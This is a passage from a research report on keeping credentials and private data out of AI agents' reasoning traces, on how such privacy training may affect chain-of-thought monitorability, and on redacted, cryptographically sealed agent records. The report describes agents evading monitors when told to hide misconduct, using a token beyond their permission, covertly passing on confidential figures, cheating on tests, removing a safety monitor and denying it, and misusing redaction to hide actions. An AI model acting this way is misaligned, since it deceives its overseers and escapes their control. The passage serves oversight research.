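Here |v| is the length of v, and λ sets the strength of the push. The vector points towards leaking, so λ must be negative to reduce leaks. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for leaking traces and (1, 1) for clean ones. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives (1, 0). With λ = −0.5, a state of (2.5, 1) becomes (2, 1), which is closer to the clean average. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

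Batra and colleagues used another 15% of the prompts to choose λ and tested the method on the remaining 2,912. They measured leakage as the share of traces in which GPT-4o mini flagged a detail as inappropriate for the situation.

| Model | Traces that leaked | Utility of answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.76 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.11 → 0.11 |

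The paper reports these as reductions of 18%, 18% and 31%, relative to each starting rate. After steering, QwQ still leaked in six traces out of ten. The DeepSeek result has little practical meaning because the model scored so low on the tasks before steering.

The choice of layer is also puzzling. The paper places the leakage in the final 20% of layers, but only QwQ's results come close to that. The researchers compared the activity of individual neurons before leaking traces and before clean ones, and counted the neurons in each layer that clearly differed. The counts peaked around layers 49 to 51 of 64 in QwQ, 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama, and 14 to 15 of 28 in DeepSeek.

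SALT nevertheless steers the last layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. Information moves up through the layers, so changing the last layer's output directly affects only the next token, which is the first token of the reply. If the researchers changed that output, the rest of the trace can improve only because it starts differently, which might explain why the gains are modest.

Steering may also fail in situations unlike those used to produce the vector. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a single privacy direction and measured leaks in its answers rather than its reasoning traces. Steering roughly halved the leak rate on the paper's own scenarios, from 42.5% to 21.5%. On a second test, CONFAIDE, the same steering strength brought the rate slightly below its 24% starting point, but a weaker strength nearly doubled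 it to 47%. On a third test, about privacy law, the original strength raised the rate from 18% to 65%.

The researchers got much better results by adding three directions, one each for the type of information, the recipient and the terms on which the sender got the information. With these, Llama 3.1 didn't leak at all on either outside test. This makes sense if privacy depends on context, because no single direction could represent "sensitive". But the combination made Llama 2, an older model, leak more on CONFAIDE, and stronger pushes lowered the general quality of the responses. SALT's single vector has the same potential weakness, and Batra and colleagues tested it only on the kind of prompt it came from.

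### Why performance can drop

A model should lose little by leaving a password out of its reasoning, since it can look back at the tool output. An intermediate result is harder to leave out, because the model uses the trace as its working memory. If a nurse's agent multiplies a patient's weight of 62 kg by a dose of 15 mg per kg, the product, 930 mg, isn't recorded anywhere until the model writes it down. Anyone who knows the dose per kilogram can also work out the patient's weight from the product, so a strictly private trace would have to omit the product too.

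This doesn't explain the drop of 14 to 19 percentage points that Puerto and colleagues found in their models' maths scores, since the maths problems contained no secrets to leave out. They suspect that the models adapted too closely to a small training set. They also point to earlier research in which better instruction-following came with worse reasoning.

One of their training examples suggests a further reason for the loss. The problem asks how many tissues are left from three boxes of 160 after someone uses 210, and the instruction is to reason like Yoda. The rewritten trace describes multiplying and then subtracting but contains no numbers, and the arithmetic appears only in the answer. A model that learned to postpone its calculations would still solve problems this easy but would do badly on competition problems. If this is the cause, training examples with full calculations might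 avoid much of the loss.

Performance fell less, and less consistently, on the privacy tests themselves. On PasswordEval requests that included the right password, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, but Qwen 3 14B's rose from 73% to 83%. About 12% of the untrained 14B model's replies were malformed and scored zero, while it produced none with Staged Decoding. That could account for the whole rise, so the larger model probably didn't reason better.

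Green and colleagues found that replacing private values in a finished trace often made the answers less useful. When Puerto and colleagues applied that procedure to Qwen 3 14B, its score fell to 65%. The same model did well when trained to leave the secret out itself, so a model can lose performance when a program edits its reasoning in the middle of a task but not when it omits the secret on its own. The 4B model did worse with training than with editing, so learning to omit secrets without losing performance may require a fairly capable model.

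### Reasoning with labels

A model could also write labels such as `[PATIENT_1]` or `[PASSWORD]` in place of private values in its reasoning. Nobody has measured well how this affects the reasoning, but Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of the task, in which labels also replace the values in the prompt. Their paper, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, covers five older models and eleven benchmarks.

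Numbered labels worked well when the model only had to tell people and places apart. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 both with the original text and with labels such as `<LOC>-1`. When `[REDACTED]` replaced every item, the score fell to 0.52. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no difference.

Labels did much worse when the model needed the value itself. On questions about retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. In another question, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. With labels in place of the two prices, the model could not compare them and answered that the euro had fallen. In a question about eclipses, the labels hid the words "Earth" and "Sun", and the model chose the wrong answer.

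A model that uses labels only in its trace should do better than this, because it can still see the original prices in the prompt. But the results suggest that labels will work less well for doses, dates and account balances, because an agent often has to compare them or calculate with them. An agent rarely calculates with a password, so `[BOOKINGS_PASSWORD]` is probably enough for nearly all its reasoning, and it can add "contains a #" when that matters.

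### Beyond short tests and small models

All three methods were tested on single replies, but an agent may write hundreds of traces in one run. At a leak rate of 10% per trace, an agent that used a secret in 20 steps would leak it at least once in about 88% of runs, if the leaks were independent. They probably aren't, since a model that leaves the secret out of its early traces may well keep doing so. But a model could also stop following the instruction as the session grows, and Das and colleagues note that they studied only short and medium-length reasoning.

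The secrets were also unlike real credentials. PasswordEval's passwords are readable phrases like "HeritageRevive", and the private data in the other tests is mostly names, addresses and medical details. A model might recognise a cloud access key more easily because of its distinctive format. But coding agents, unlike chatbots, have practical reasons to repeat keys, such as building a command or comparing two settings files.

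The largest model fine-tuned in these studies has 70 billion parameters, and none is close to the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may need less training to follow a privacy instruction and lose less performance. Only their developers can test this by fine-tuning or steering them, because both methods require access to the model's internals. Puerto and colleagues suggest that developers add instructions about reasoning to the much larger training sets they already use. They avoided training by reward because it might make the reasoning trace less reliable for monitors.

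A trace that never states a secret may still reveal something about it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret number in a leading closed model's context can subtly affect the model's ordinary replies, sometimes enough for someone who has studied the model to work out the number.

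## Does keeping secrets out of reasoning make agents harder to monitor?

Puerto and colleagues reduced leaks by training models to obey instructions about their own reasoning. Many safety researchers would rather models stayed bad at this. A model that can leave a password out of its reasoning trace might also be able to leave out a plan to sabotage a project, and a monitor reading the trace would find nothing wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested whether privacy training has this effect, and the related evidence is mixed. For credentials, writing a label in place of the value removes much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but sometimes a monitor needs the value itself.

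### Why the two fields disagree

Privacy researchers count a model's control over its reasoning as a success, but *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper on safety, calls the same ability undesirable because it "could allow models to suppress signs of misbehavior".

Privacy researchers usually have in mind an honest but careless model whose reasoning trace reaches a stranger, while safety researchers have in mind a model that may be hiding something from the monitor that reads its trace. A company that archives its agents' sessions has to plan for both cases.

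The disagreement is partly about what a model's ability to control its reasoning implies for monitoring. Controllability tests measure how a model responds when openly asked to change its reasoning. A model could score highly and never hide anything on its own initiative, while one that ignores such requests might still control its reasoning when it has a motive of its own.

### How researchers measure control

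The ICML paper introduced a test suite called CoT-Control. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. There are more than 13,000 tasks. The score is simple:

controllability = traces that follow the instruction / all traces

Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions about its reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome". Models were much better at following instructions in their answers. Larger models had more control over their reasoning traces, but control was lower with harder problems, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models also showed little control when they were given an incentive to evade a monitor instead of being asked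 directly. The researchers were "cautiously optimistic", but recommended that developers keep measuring this control.

Later models give less reason for optimism. *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (Nishimura-Gasparian, 2026), a research note for METR, cites controllability scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, compares newer models. Its figures cover only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer traces are harder to control, so they don't continue the earlier series.

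| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one task, models were told to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace, and it still answered correctly.

Britain's AI Security Institute got higher figures in its own tests, 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model controls its reasoning better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. Anthropic also tested the model with a second prompt, supplied by the institute, that had led earlier Claude models to show more control. If the institute used a similar prompt on Astra,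 that could partly explain why its figures are higher than OpenAI's.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's score rose so much, but it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the pattern in the ICML paper, and it rose alongside the model's ability to solve problems without writing down any reasoning.

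This may be good for privacy. Telling open models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made little difference in Otroshi Shahreza's tests, but the same instruction might work on a model like Astra. CoT-Control tasks don't involve secrets, so someone would have to test whether it does.

### What 240 examples changed

Nishimura-Gasparian tested how much training it takes to give a model more control over its reasoning. The experiment used four open models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model first worked through prompts that contained no instruction about reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian then edited the reasoning traces to follow one of six instructions, such as writing in capitals, leaving out commas, staying under a word limit or reasoning in another language. GPT-4.1 did the shortening and translating. Finally, Nishimura-Gasparian trained each model on its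 own edited traces.

After training on only 240 examples, the models' average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Most of the test's instructions differ from those in the training data. The main overlap is writing in capitals, and without it the gain falls from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0. The GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. Leaving out particular words was among the skills that improved most, although the closest training instruction was to leave out commas.

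A model that scores 8.8% still fails more than 90% of the time, but Nishimura-Gasparian takes the quick gain as a sign that the models already had the ability and needed little training to use it. Following an instruction can also ruin a reasoning trace. When the trained GPT-OSS-120B was asked to put "meow" between words, it did so but produced no coherent reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian thinks leading developers are unlikely to train for controllability directly, and calls the setup somewhat unrealistic for that reason. Privacy concerns may change this, because Puerto and colleagues want developers to include such training. The METR experiment didn't test whether the trained models became harder to monitor. Nishimura-Gasparian left that for later work.

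### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced a separate set of tests that measure how much a monitor can learn from a trace. In each test, one model does a task, and a second model reads the trace and answers a question about what the first one did. The tests come in three types.

| Type | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
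| Intervention | Whether something the researchers added influenced the answer | The prompt includes a hint to a science question |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The monitor names the theorems used in a physics problem |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a certain property | The model describes a chart that it never received |

A monitor can catch every bad case simply by flagging everything, so the score also has to count false alarms. OpenAI's summary measure is the square of a geometric mean:

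g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears none of the good cases.

When OpenAI ran these tests on Astra, its traces were less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most trace lengths. The main reason was that Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most, but not all, of the gap disappeared at longer lengths. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to that opinion.

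Astra therefore has more control over its reasoning and is harder to monitor, but the control may not be what makes it harder to monitor. Both changes could come from Astra needing less written reasoning. A model that needs less can still solve a problem when its trace is short, or when it fills the trace with something else on request. The AI Security Institute estimates that Astra can solve competition maths problems without written reasoning at a difficulty that corresponds to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

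When OpenAI told Astra to hide misconduct, the model sometimes evaded monitors. Monitors that saw its actions generally did better than monitors that saw only its reasoning. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Empty traces are a particular concern in privacy training, which also made them common in Qwen 3 8B. Anyone training a model for privacy should check for them first.

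### Leaving things out is a separate skill

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared controllability with monitorability across twelve open models. They gave each model eight kinds of instruction. Six were to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to change the style, such as by writing in Spanish. The other two were to leave out a particular word and to leave out first-person words such as "I".

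Models that were good at adding text tended to be good at changing style, but often weren't good at leaving things out. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, wrote 96% of its reasoning in Spanish when asked, but never omitted a forbidden word. GLM-5.2 omitted it 57% of the time. An average controllability score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can keep a password out of its trace.

The researchers then calculated correlations, which run from −1 (the models best at one thing are worst at the other) to 1 (both rankings are the same). These are the two clearest contrasts:

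| What the monitor had to detect | Adding text or changing style | Omitting a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems used in a physics problem | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Influence of a hint on a science answer | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

Models better at adding text or changing style were easier to monitor here, while models better at leaving things out were harder to monitor. But the relationships were mostly weak on two other tests and mixed on a third. On a test about moral judgements, all eight kinds of control were associated with easier monitoring.

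Twelve models are too few to support firm conclusions, and Van Deventer and colleagues present the correlations only as descriptive. In the physics test, every model scored between 0.87 and 0.96, so small measurement errors could change the ranking. In the moral test, nearly every score was close to zero.

Trace length might also explain the negative correlations. A model failed the omission test if the forbidden word appeared even once, so a model that writes little is more likely to pass by chance. Shorter traces also give a monitor less to read. Brevity helps less with the scores for adding text and changing style, which mostly measure what fraction of the trace complies. The correlations don't adjust for trace length, so a repeat of the study should control for it.

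The study also gives a reason to trust low controllability scores less, since they may partly reflect how models usually begin a trace. Many instructions apply from the first word, where models strongly favor certain openings. Qwen3-32B assigned "Okay" a 99.4% probability even when the instruction ruled it out. When the researchers prevented the usual openings, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo 3.1 32B. Leaving something out later in the trace doesn't require changing the opening, so a low score may understate a model's ability to do it.

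Van Deventer and colleagues also cite work by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. Whether a model's controllability predicted how much it later obscured its reasoning depended on the kind of control. Skill at starting sentences with a set phrase predicted it, but skill at changing letters between upper and lower case did not. Since starting sentences with a set phrase means adding text, this counts against a simple division in which adding text is harmless and leaving it out is dangerous.

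### Penalising what a model writes

How an agent is trained to keep secrets out of its reasoning may matter as much as the skill itself. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to conceal its intentions. Suppose a coding agent cheats on its tests and says so in its reasoning. If the developer penalises that reasoning, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. The second may well be easier, particularly if cheating still earns a reward.

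Penalising a model for copying a password into its trace differs from penalising reasoning that reveals cheating, because the copied password is itself the problem rather than evidence of one. A model that stops writing the password has done what the developer wanted. The danger is that it learns to leave out more than the password. For example, a trace might explain that the agent is borrowing a colleague's password and then quote it. The model could avoid the penalty by removing only the password or by dropping the whole explanation, and a penalty based only on whether the password appears would not distinguish between the two.

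Some evidence comes from accidents in training. OpenAI discovered that the programs that assigned rewards could see the reasoning traces during part of the training for several models. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three Claude models. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce it. The monitorability score on the tests by Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, for comparison and found that the score was unaffected.

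*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. It also describes how a serious loss of monitorability could go unnoticed. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and got a lower reward only in those, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

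The same could happen with credentials, because serious misuse is rare. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%). If privacy training made a model silent about only those cases, an average score would hardly change.

Redwood Research adds that rewarding or penalising a model's answers can also change its reasoning. A developer who penalises leaks only in the answers may therefore still change the reasoning trace.

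### Would a label be enough?

A monitor usually needs to know which credential an agent used, where and why, but not its characters. One of OpenAI's flagged cases is a good test. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked in a running service's settings, found the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without clear permission. A trace about this could take three forms:

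| What the trace contains | What a monitor learns |
|---|---|
| "The settings contain the token" and its characters, "so I'll use it to read Slack" | The agent took a service's token and used it; anyone who reads the trace can now do the same |
| "The settings contain `[NOTIFIER_TOKEN]`, so I'll use it to read Slack" | The agent took a service's token and used it |
| "I'll read Slack to find the duplicates" | Nothing suspicious |

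The label protects the token without removing anything the monitor needs. The third version protects it equally well but hides the misuse. A test that only searches for leaked strings would give the last two versions the same score, so privacy researchers should also check whether the trace still mentions that the agent used a credential. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, so monitors need traces that mention what the agent does with them.

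A label can be insufficient, for example when the agent uses somebody else's key. Suppose the ferry company gives its agent a login that can only read the bookings, but the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script and uses that instead. If both passwords appear in the trace as `[DB_PASSWORD]`, the monitor sees an ordinary login. Consistent placeholders would reveal the switch, but only if something other than the model assigns them, since the model could mislabel a password by mistake or on purpose.

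Leaving a secret value out of the record also makes monitoring harder when the value is evidence of a theft. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent had to write a recap of a conference while secretly passing on a company's confidential quarterly figures. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did so, disguising the figures. To prove that a strange string in the recap is the company's revenue, an investigator has to decode it and compare it with the original number, which a record containing only `[Q1_REVENUE]` doesn't include.

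Private data causes a more basic difficulty, because a private fact is often the reason for a decision. In one of Van Deventer and colleagues' intervention tests, the model gets stored information about a user and is then asked for advice. The monitor has to tell whether that information influenced the recommendation. Monitors did very well, scoring from 0.87 to 0.98. They could do much worse on a model trained never to mention users' personal details, even if the model behaved exactly as its developer intended. A label such as `[HEALTH_CONDITION]` would show that a health condition played a part, but a monitor checking for unfair treatment might need to know which condition.

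These exceptions matter less when the monitor reads more than the trace. OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra also reads tool calls and their results, where the original token or figure normally still appears. Using a label in the trace then hides very little, because the monitor can look up the value a few lines earlier. The exceptions matter most when a company has also redacted the rest of the record. Reasons are harder to recover than values, since they may appear only in the trace, so privacy training should not remove them.

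### An experiment that could settle it

Correlations across models can't show what privacy training does to any one of them. The twelve models differ in size, developer, training data and style, and any of these could affect both controllability and monitorability. A direct test would start with several copies of the same model and treat each differently:

- one copy gets no further training;
- one trains on ordinary examples with no instructions about reasoning, to show what extra training does by itself;
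- one learns to leave secrets out;
- one learns to replace them with labels;
- one receives a penalty whenever a secret appears in its trace.

Researchers would then measure leaks and run the tests by Guan and colleagues on every copy, with and without a privacy instruction. They would compare traces of similar length and report empty ones separately instead of discarding them. They would also need tasks that tempt an agent to misuse a credential, such as one where using a colleague's key would be quicker than asking for permission. Monitors would read the trace alone, the actions alone and then the full record, to show whether the rest of the record makes up for information missing from the trace.

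Developers would know which kind of privacy training to use if the copy trained on labels were as easy to monitor as the one trained on ordinary examples, and the copy that leaves secrets out were harder to monitor. If both privacy-trained copies became harder to monitor even on tasks that contain no secrets, the training would have taught them to be reticent in general, which is what safety researchers fear.

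Detecting rare misbehaviour would require a very large test. If a model mentions misusing a credential in one run out of 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the rate, they would need roughly 47,000 runs of each copy. OpenAI's simulation for Astra was larger than that, so at least one developer could run such a test.

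## How can overseers see enough without exposing secrets to everyone else?

A company can restrict access to the full record of an agent's work and give other readers copies with less in them. An investigator tracing a stolen password needs the actual characters, but a colleague reviewing a pull request can usually work with a label in their place, and a customer may only want to know that the repair succeeded. Overseers can return to the original when a detail turns out to matter. The drawback is that most readers have to trust whoever prepared their copy, although there are ways to reduce how much trust they need.

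### Three versions of one record

For the ferry company's session, the versions could look like this:

| Version | What it contains about the test login | Who can open it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed full record | The command with `tide#Lantern7`, the reasoning and the tool output | Automated monitors; two named people acting together | One year, or longer during an investigation |
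| Redacted working copy | The same text with `[BOOKINGS_PASSWORD]` in place of the password | Developers and reviewers on the project | Three years |
| Summary | "The agent confirmed that the stored login works" | Managers and customers | As long as the project exists |

The full record is encrypted, and nobody opens it during ordinary work. Someone who needs it states a reason, a second person approves, and the permission covers one session and expires after a day or so. An *access log* records who opened what and when. The people who can open the records must not be able to edit this log, and somebody else has to read it from time to time. Otherwise an employee could look up a famous passenger without anyone noticing.

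If the company encrypts each session with a separate key, it can delete a session by destroying that key. This also makes the copies in old backups unreadable, so the company doesn't have to find and erase them one by one.

The deletion date is hard to choose. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its security incidents seven months after it happened. A company that deleted full records after six months would have lost the evidence by then. But keeping old records is risky, since most of those stolen from Cursor were from the year before. One compromise is to keep the redacted copy longer than the original, as in the table, provided the redactor leaves in details that a later search might need, such as IP addresses.

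Sealing an archive on a company server also achieves little if the agent saves another copy of the session on the developer's laptop. The company has to disable local saving, delete the local copy sooner, or encrypt it as well.

### What providers show of the reasoning

Providers of closed models already keep two versions of the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says users and developers don't see the raw trace "except potentially in summarized form". The stated reasons are that the trace may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as a draft answer the model then rejects, and that OpenAI doesn't want competitors to have it.

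OpenAI gave a further reason for hiding the trace when it introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. It wanted to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, so it couldn't train the model to make the trace comply with policy or please users. It also didn't want users to see what a trace without that training might contain. Korbak and colleagues feared that developers would train visible traces to look safe, and hiding the trace relieves the pressure to do so.

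Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic's API has returned summaries of the model's reasoning, written by a separate model. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. With an open-weight model, by contrast, whoever runs it has the whole reasoning trace and can decide who else sees it.

With a closed model, the overseer that knows the most about an agent's task may not have the fullest record of its reasoning. The ferry company knows what its agent was supposed to do but gets only a summary of the reasoning. The provider has the full trace but knows much less about the company, so it might not realise, for example, that a database the agent logged in to belongs to another department. Outside evaluators can sometimes negotiate more access. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test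 internal models with access to the models' reasoning.

A summary tends to keep the main line of a trace and drop the asides, and an aside may be what an overseer most needs. When OpenAI's Astra model used a service's token to read Slack, the trace might have included a remark like "I don't have access myself, but this token does." A fair summary of the whole trace could be "The agent checked Slack for duplicate notifications." Leaving out the remark need not be deliberate, since most of the trace was about notifications. Summaries are also likely to omit doubts, rejected plans and exact wording.

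Summaries do not reliably protect secrets either. Green and colleagues found private data in about a third or more of the reasoning summaries they examined, so summaries need redaction just as traces do. Summaries are also harder to check than redacted copies. They share few exact words with the trace, so a reader cannot check them against it mechanically.

### Checking a redacted copy against the original

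Suppose a reviewer gets a record with one entry blacked out. The company says that the entry contained a password and that everything else is as the agent left it. A *cryptographic commitment* lets the reviewer check the second claim without seeing the entry. It is a short code that fixes a piece of text without revealing it:

c = H(r, e)

Here e is the entry, r is a long random number and H is a hash function. The company makes a new r for every entry. It then links the commitments into a chain, in which each value depends on the one before:

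h₁ = H(0, c₁), h₂ = H(h₁, c₂), h₃ = H(h₂, c₃)

The table shows a session with three entries. The codes are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry (e) | Random number (r) | Commitment (c) | Chain value (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings file | 58d1 | a41c | 7e90 |
| Logged in with `tide#Lantern7` | c07b | 3f5e | b2d6 |
| Opened pull request 212 | 19fa | e883 | 04cc |

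When the session ends, the company gives the last chain value, 04cc, to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. This seals the record. Months later, the reviewer receives the text and random numbers of entries 1 and 3, but only the commitment 3f5e for entry 2. The check goes like this:

1. Hash 58d1 with "Read the settings file". The result is a41c, and hashing 0 with a41c gives 7e90.
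2. Hash 7e90 with the commitment from the redacted entry, 3f5e. The result is b2d6.
3. Hash 19fa with "Opened pull request 212". The result is e883, and hashing b2d6 with e883 gives 04cc.
4. Compare this with the value that the auditor holds. They match.

If someone at the company had rewritten entry 2 after the session, its commitment and every chain value after it would have changed, so the last value would no longer be 04cc. Removing or swapping entries would have the same effect. To escape detection, the forger would have to find different text that produces the same commitment, which nobody can do in practice with a modern hash function.

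The random number stops the reviewer from finding the password by hashing likely passwords until one produces 3f5e. Entry 2's random number, c07b, stays in the sealed record. If a court later needs that entry, the company can hand over its text and c07b without revealing the other redacted entries. The court can then confirm that the text and the number together produce 3f5e.

Entries should be small. If one entry is a 300-line settings file with a single password in it, redacting the entry hides 299 harmless lines. The company can instead make a separate commitment for each line, or even for each part of a command, and withhold only the part with the password.

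The order of redaction and sealing also matters. The NovaFabric recorder redacts its files before it seals them, so the seal can show that nobody changed the redacted text, but not what the redaction removed. Sealing the files first makes the seal cover the original text, but the company then has to store the original.

The matching value proves that nobody altered the record after the company sealed it, but not that the entries were true or complete. If the agent wrote "ran all tests" without running any, the chain would preserve the false statement. The host program could also have dropped an entry before making the commitment, or the company could have left out a whole session. Comparing the record with one kept elsewhere, such as a credential broker's log, can expose some of these gaps.

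The reviewer also can't tell whether the company had a good reason to redact entry 2. A company could hide an embarrassing action behind the label `[PASSWORD]`, and the chain would still match. An auditor with access to the originals can check for this by opening a random sample of the redacted entries. If 5% of a company's redactions were improper, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. At 1%, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

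### Monitors that pass on only alerts

An automated monitor can read full records without any person seeing them. It runs inside the protected archive and sends out only an *alert* when it finds something suspicious. An alert for the ferry company might read:

`session 318 | credential used outside the task | steps 14–17 | high priority`

A person then asks for permission to open those four steps. If people had opened only the sessions that OpenAI's monitor flagged in its simulation for Astra, they would have read roughly one session in 1,600.

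Alerts can also leak secrets. A monitor that writes alerts in free text could quote the password as evidence. Models are prone to this, as Wang and colleagues found when they asked models to write notes about screenshots. Fixed fields, like those in the example, leave much less room for a secret.

Anthropic searched for security incidents in much this way, applying a simple filter and then having Claude do the reading. According to Anthropic, the archive included the work of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many other evaluations and the logs of *subagents*, helpers that an agent gives parts of a task. Much of this material came from the company's own tests and training. Searching customers' sessions on the same scale would raise harder privacy questions, even if no person read the sessions.

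*Aggregate analysis* gives people even less detail. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that many thousands of conversations were about fixing web pages, but wouldn't see any of them. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, a pattern that was hard to see in any single conversation. It also uses Clio in its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude.

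Clio's privacy safeguards limit its use in investigations. A minimum group size protects a user whose request is unusual, but it would also hide an incident that happened only once. Anthropic's search found only four incidents, and any sensible minimum would exclude a group of four. Aggregate analysis is better suited to measuring common behavior, such as how often agents read credentials they don't need.

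Someone also has to find out what the monitor misses, which the alerts can't show. One way is to plant sessions with known misconduct in the archive and count how many the monitor flags. This exposes no private data, but planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones. The other way is to have people read some sessions that the monitor passed as harmless. Most will in fact be harmless, so a company has to expose some innocent users' data to learn whether its monitor works.

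### Who should do the redacting?

An agent can probably spot secrets in its own record that a scanner would miss. If it has just read a patient's file, for example, it can recognize that a sentence about a clinic reveals an illness, even though the words are ordinary. But the record exists so that people can check the agent, and an agent that can redact it can remove whatever would count against it. It could replace "I'll borrow a colleague's password for this" with the label `[PRIVATE]`, and a reader would probably assume that the label protected somebody's data.

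OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). An agent that does this could presumably also misuse a redaction tool.

Developers do instruct their models not to behave this way. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Model Spec OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 has a new section telling the model to support oversight actively, make its actions legible and flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. A new note also forbids getting around a restriction by delegation, so an agent that isn't allowed to edit a log shouldn't ask another agent to do it. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, likewise tells Claude not to evade monitoring.

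Another change to OpenAI's Spec goes in the opposite direction by letting users override the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Previously, nobody could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may change little in practice. An employee might be able to tell an agent not to mention that it had deleted some files, so a company shouldn't rely on the agent to report such deletions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

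It is safer to have separate software write the redacted copy, with the agent unable to change the software, the original or the copy. The agent can still help by tagging sensitive text, and the software can use these tags along with its own rules. The 2025 Model Spec already asked models to pass on information about a text's sensitivity and source to any authorised tool that accepts it. If the agent dishonestly tags text as sensitive, the text disappears from the redacted copy, but a monitor reading the full record still sees it. An agent that tags far more than similar agents do would also deserve a closer look.

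Separate redaction software also makes mistakes, including the misses and false alarms described earlier. If the redactor is a language model, a prompt injection in the record could also make it hide the next ten lines. The redactor should therefore return only the positions of sensitive text, and an ordinary program should replace the text at those positions. The model might still mask too much or too little, but it can't rewrite the record of what the agent did.

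### Saying openly that something is missing

A redacted record should mark each removal with the kind of information removed and who can open the original. Readers can then ask about what is missing, whereas without the marks they will take the record as complete. Models need a similar rule for their replies, since a user may ask about something the model has to keep confidential.

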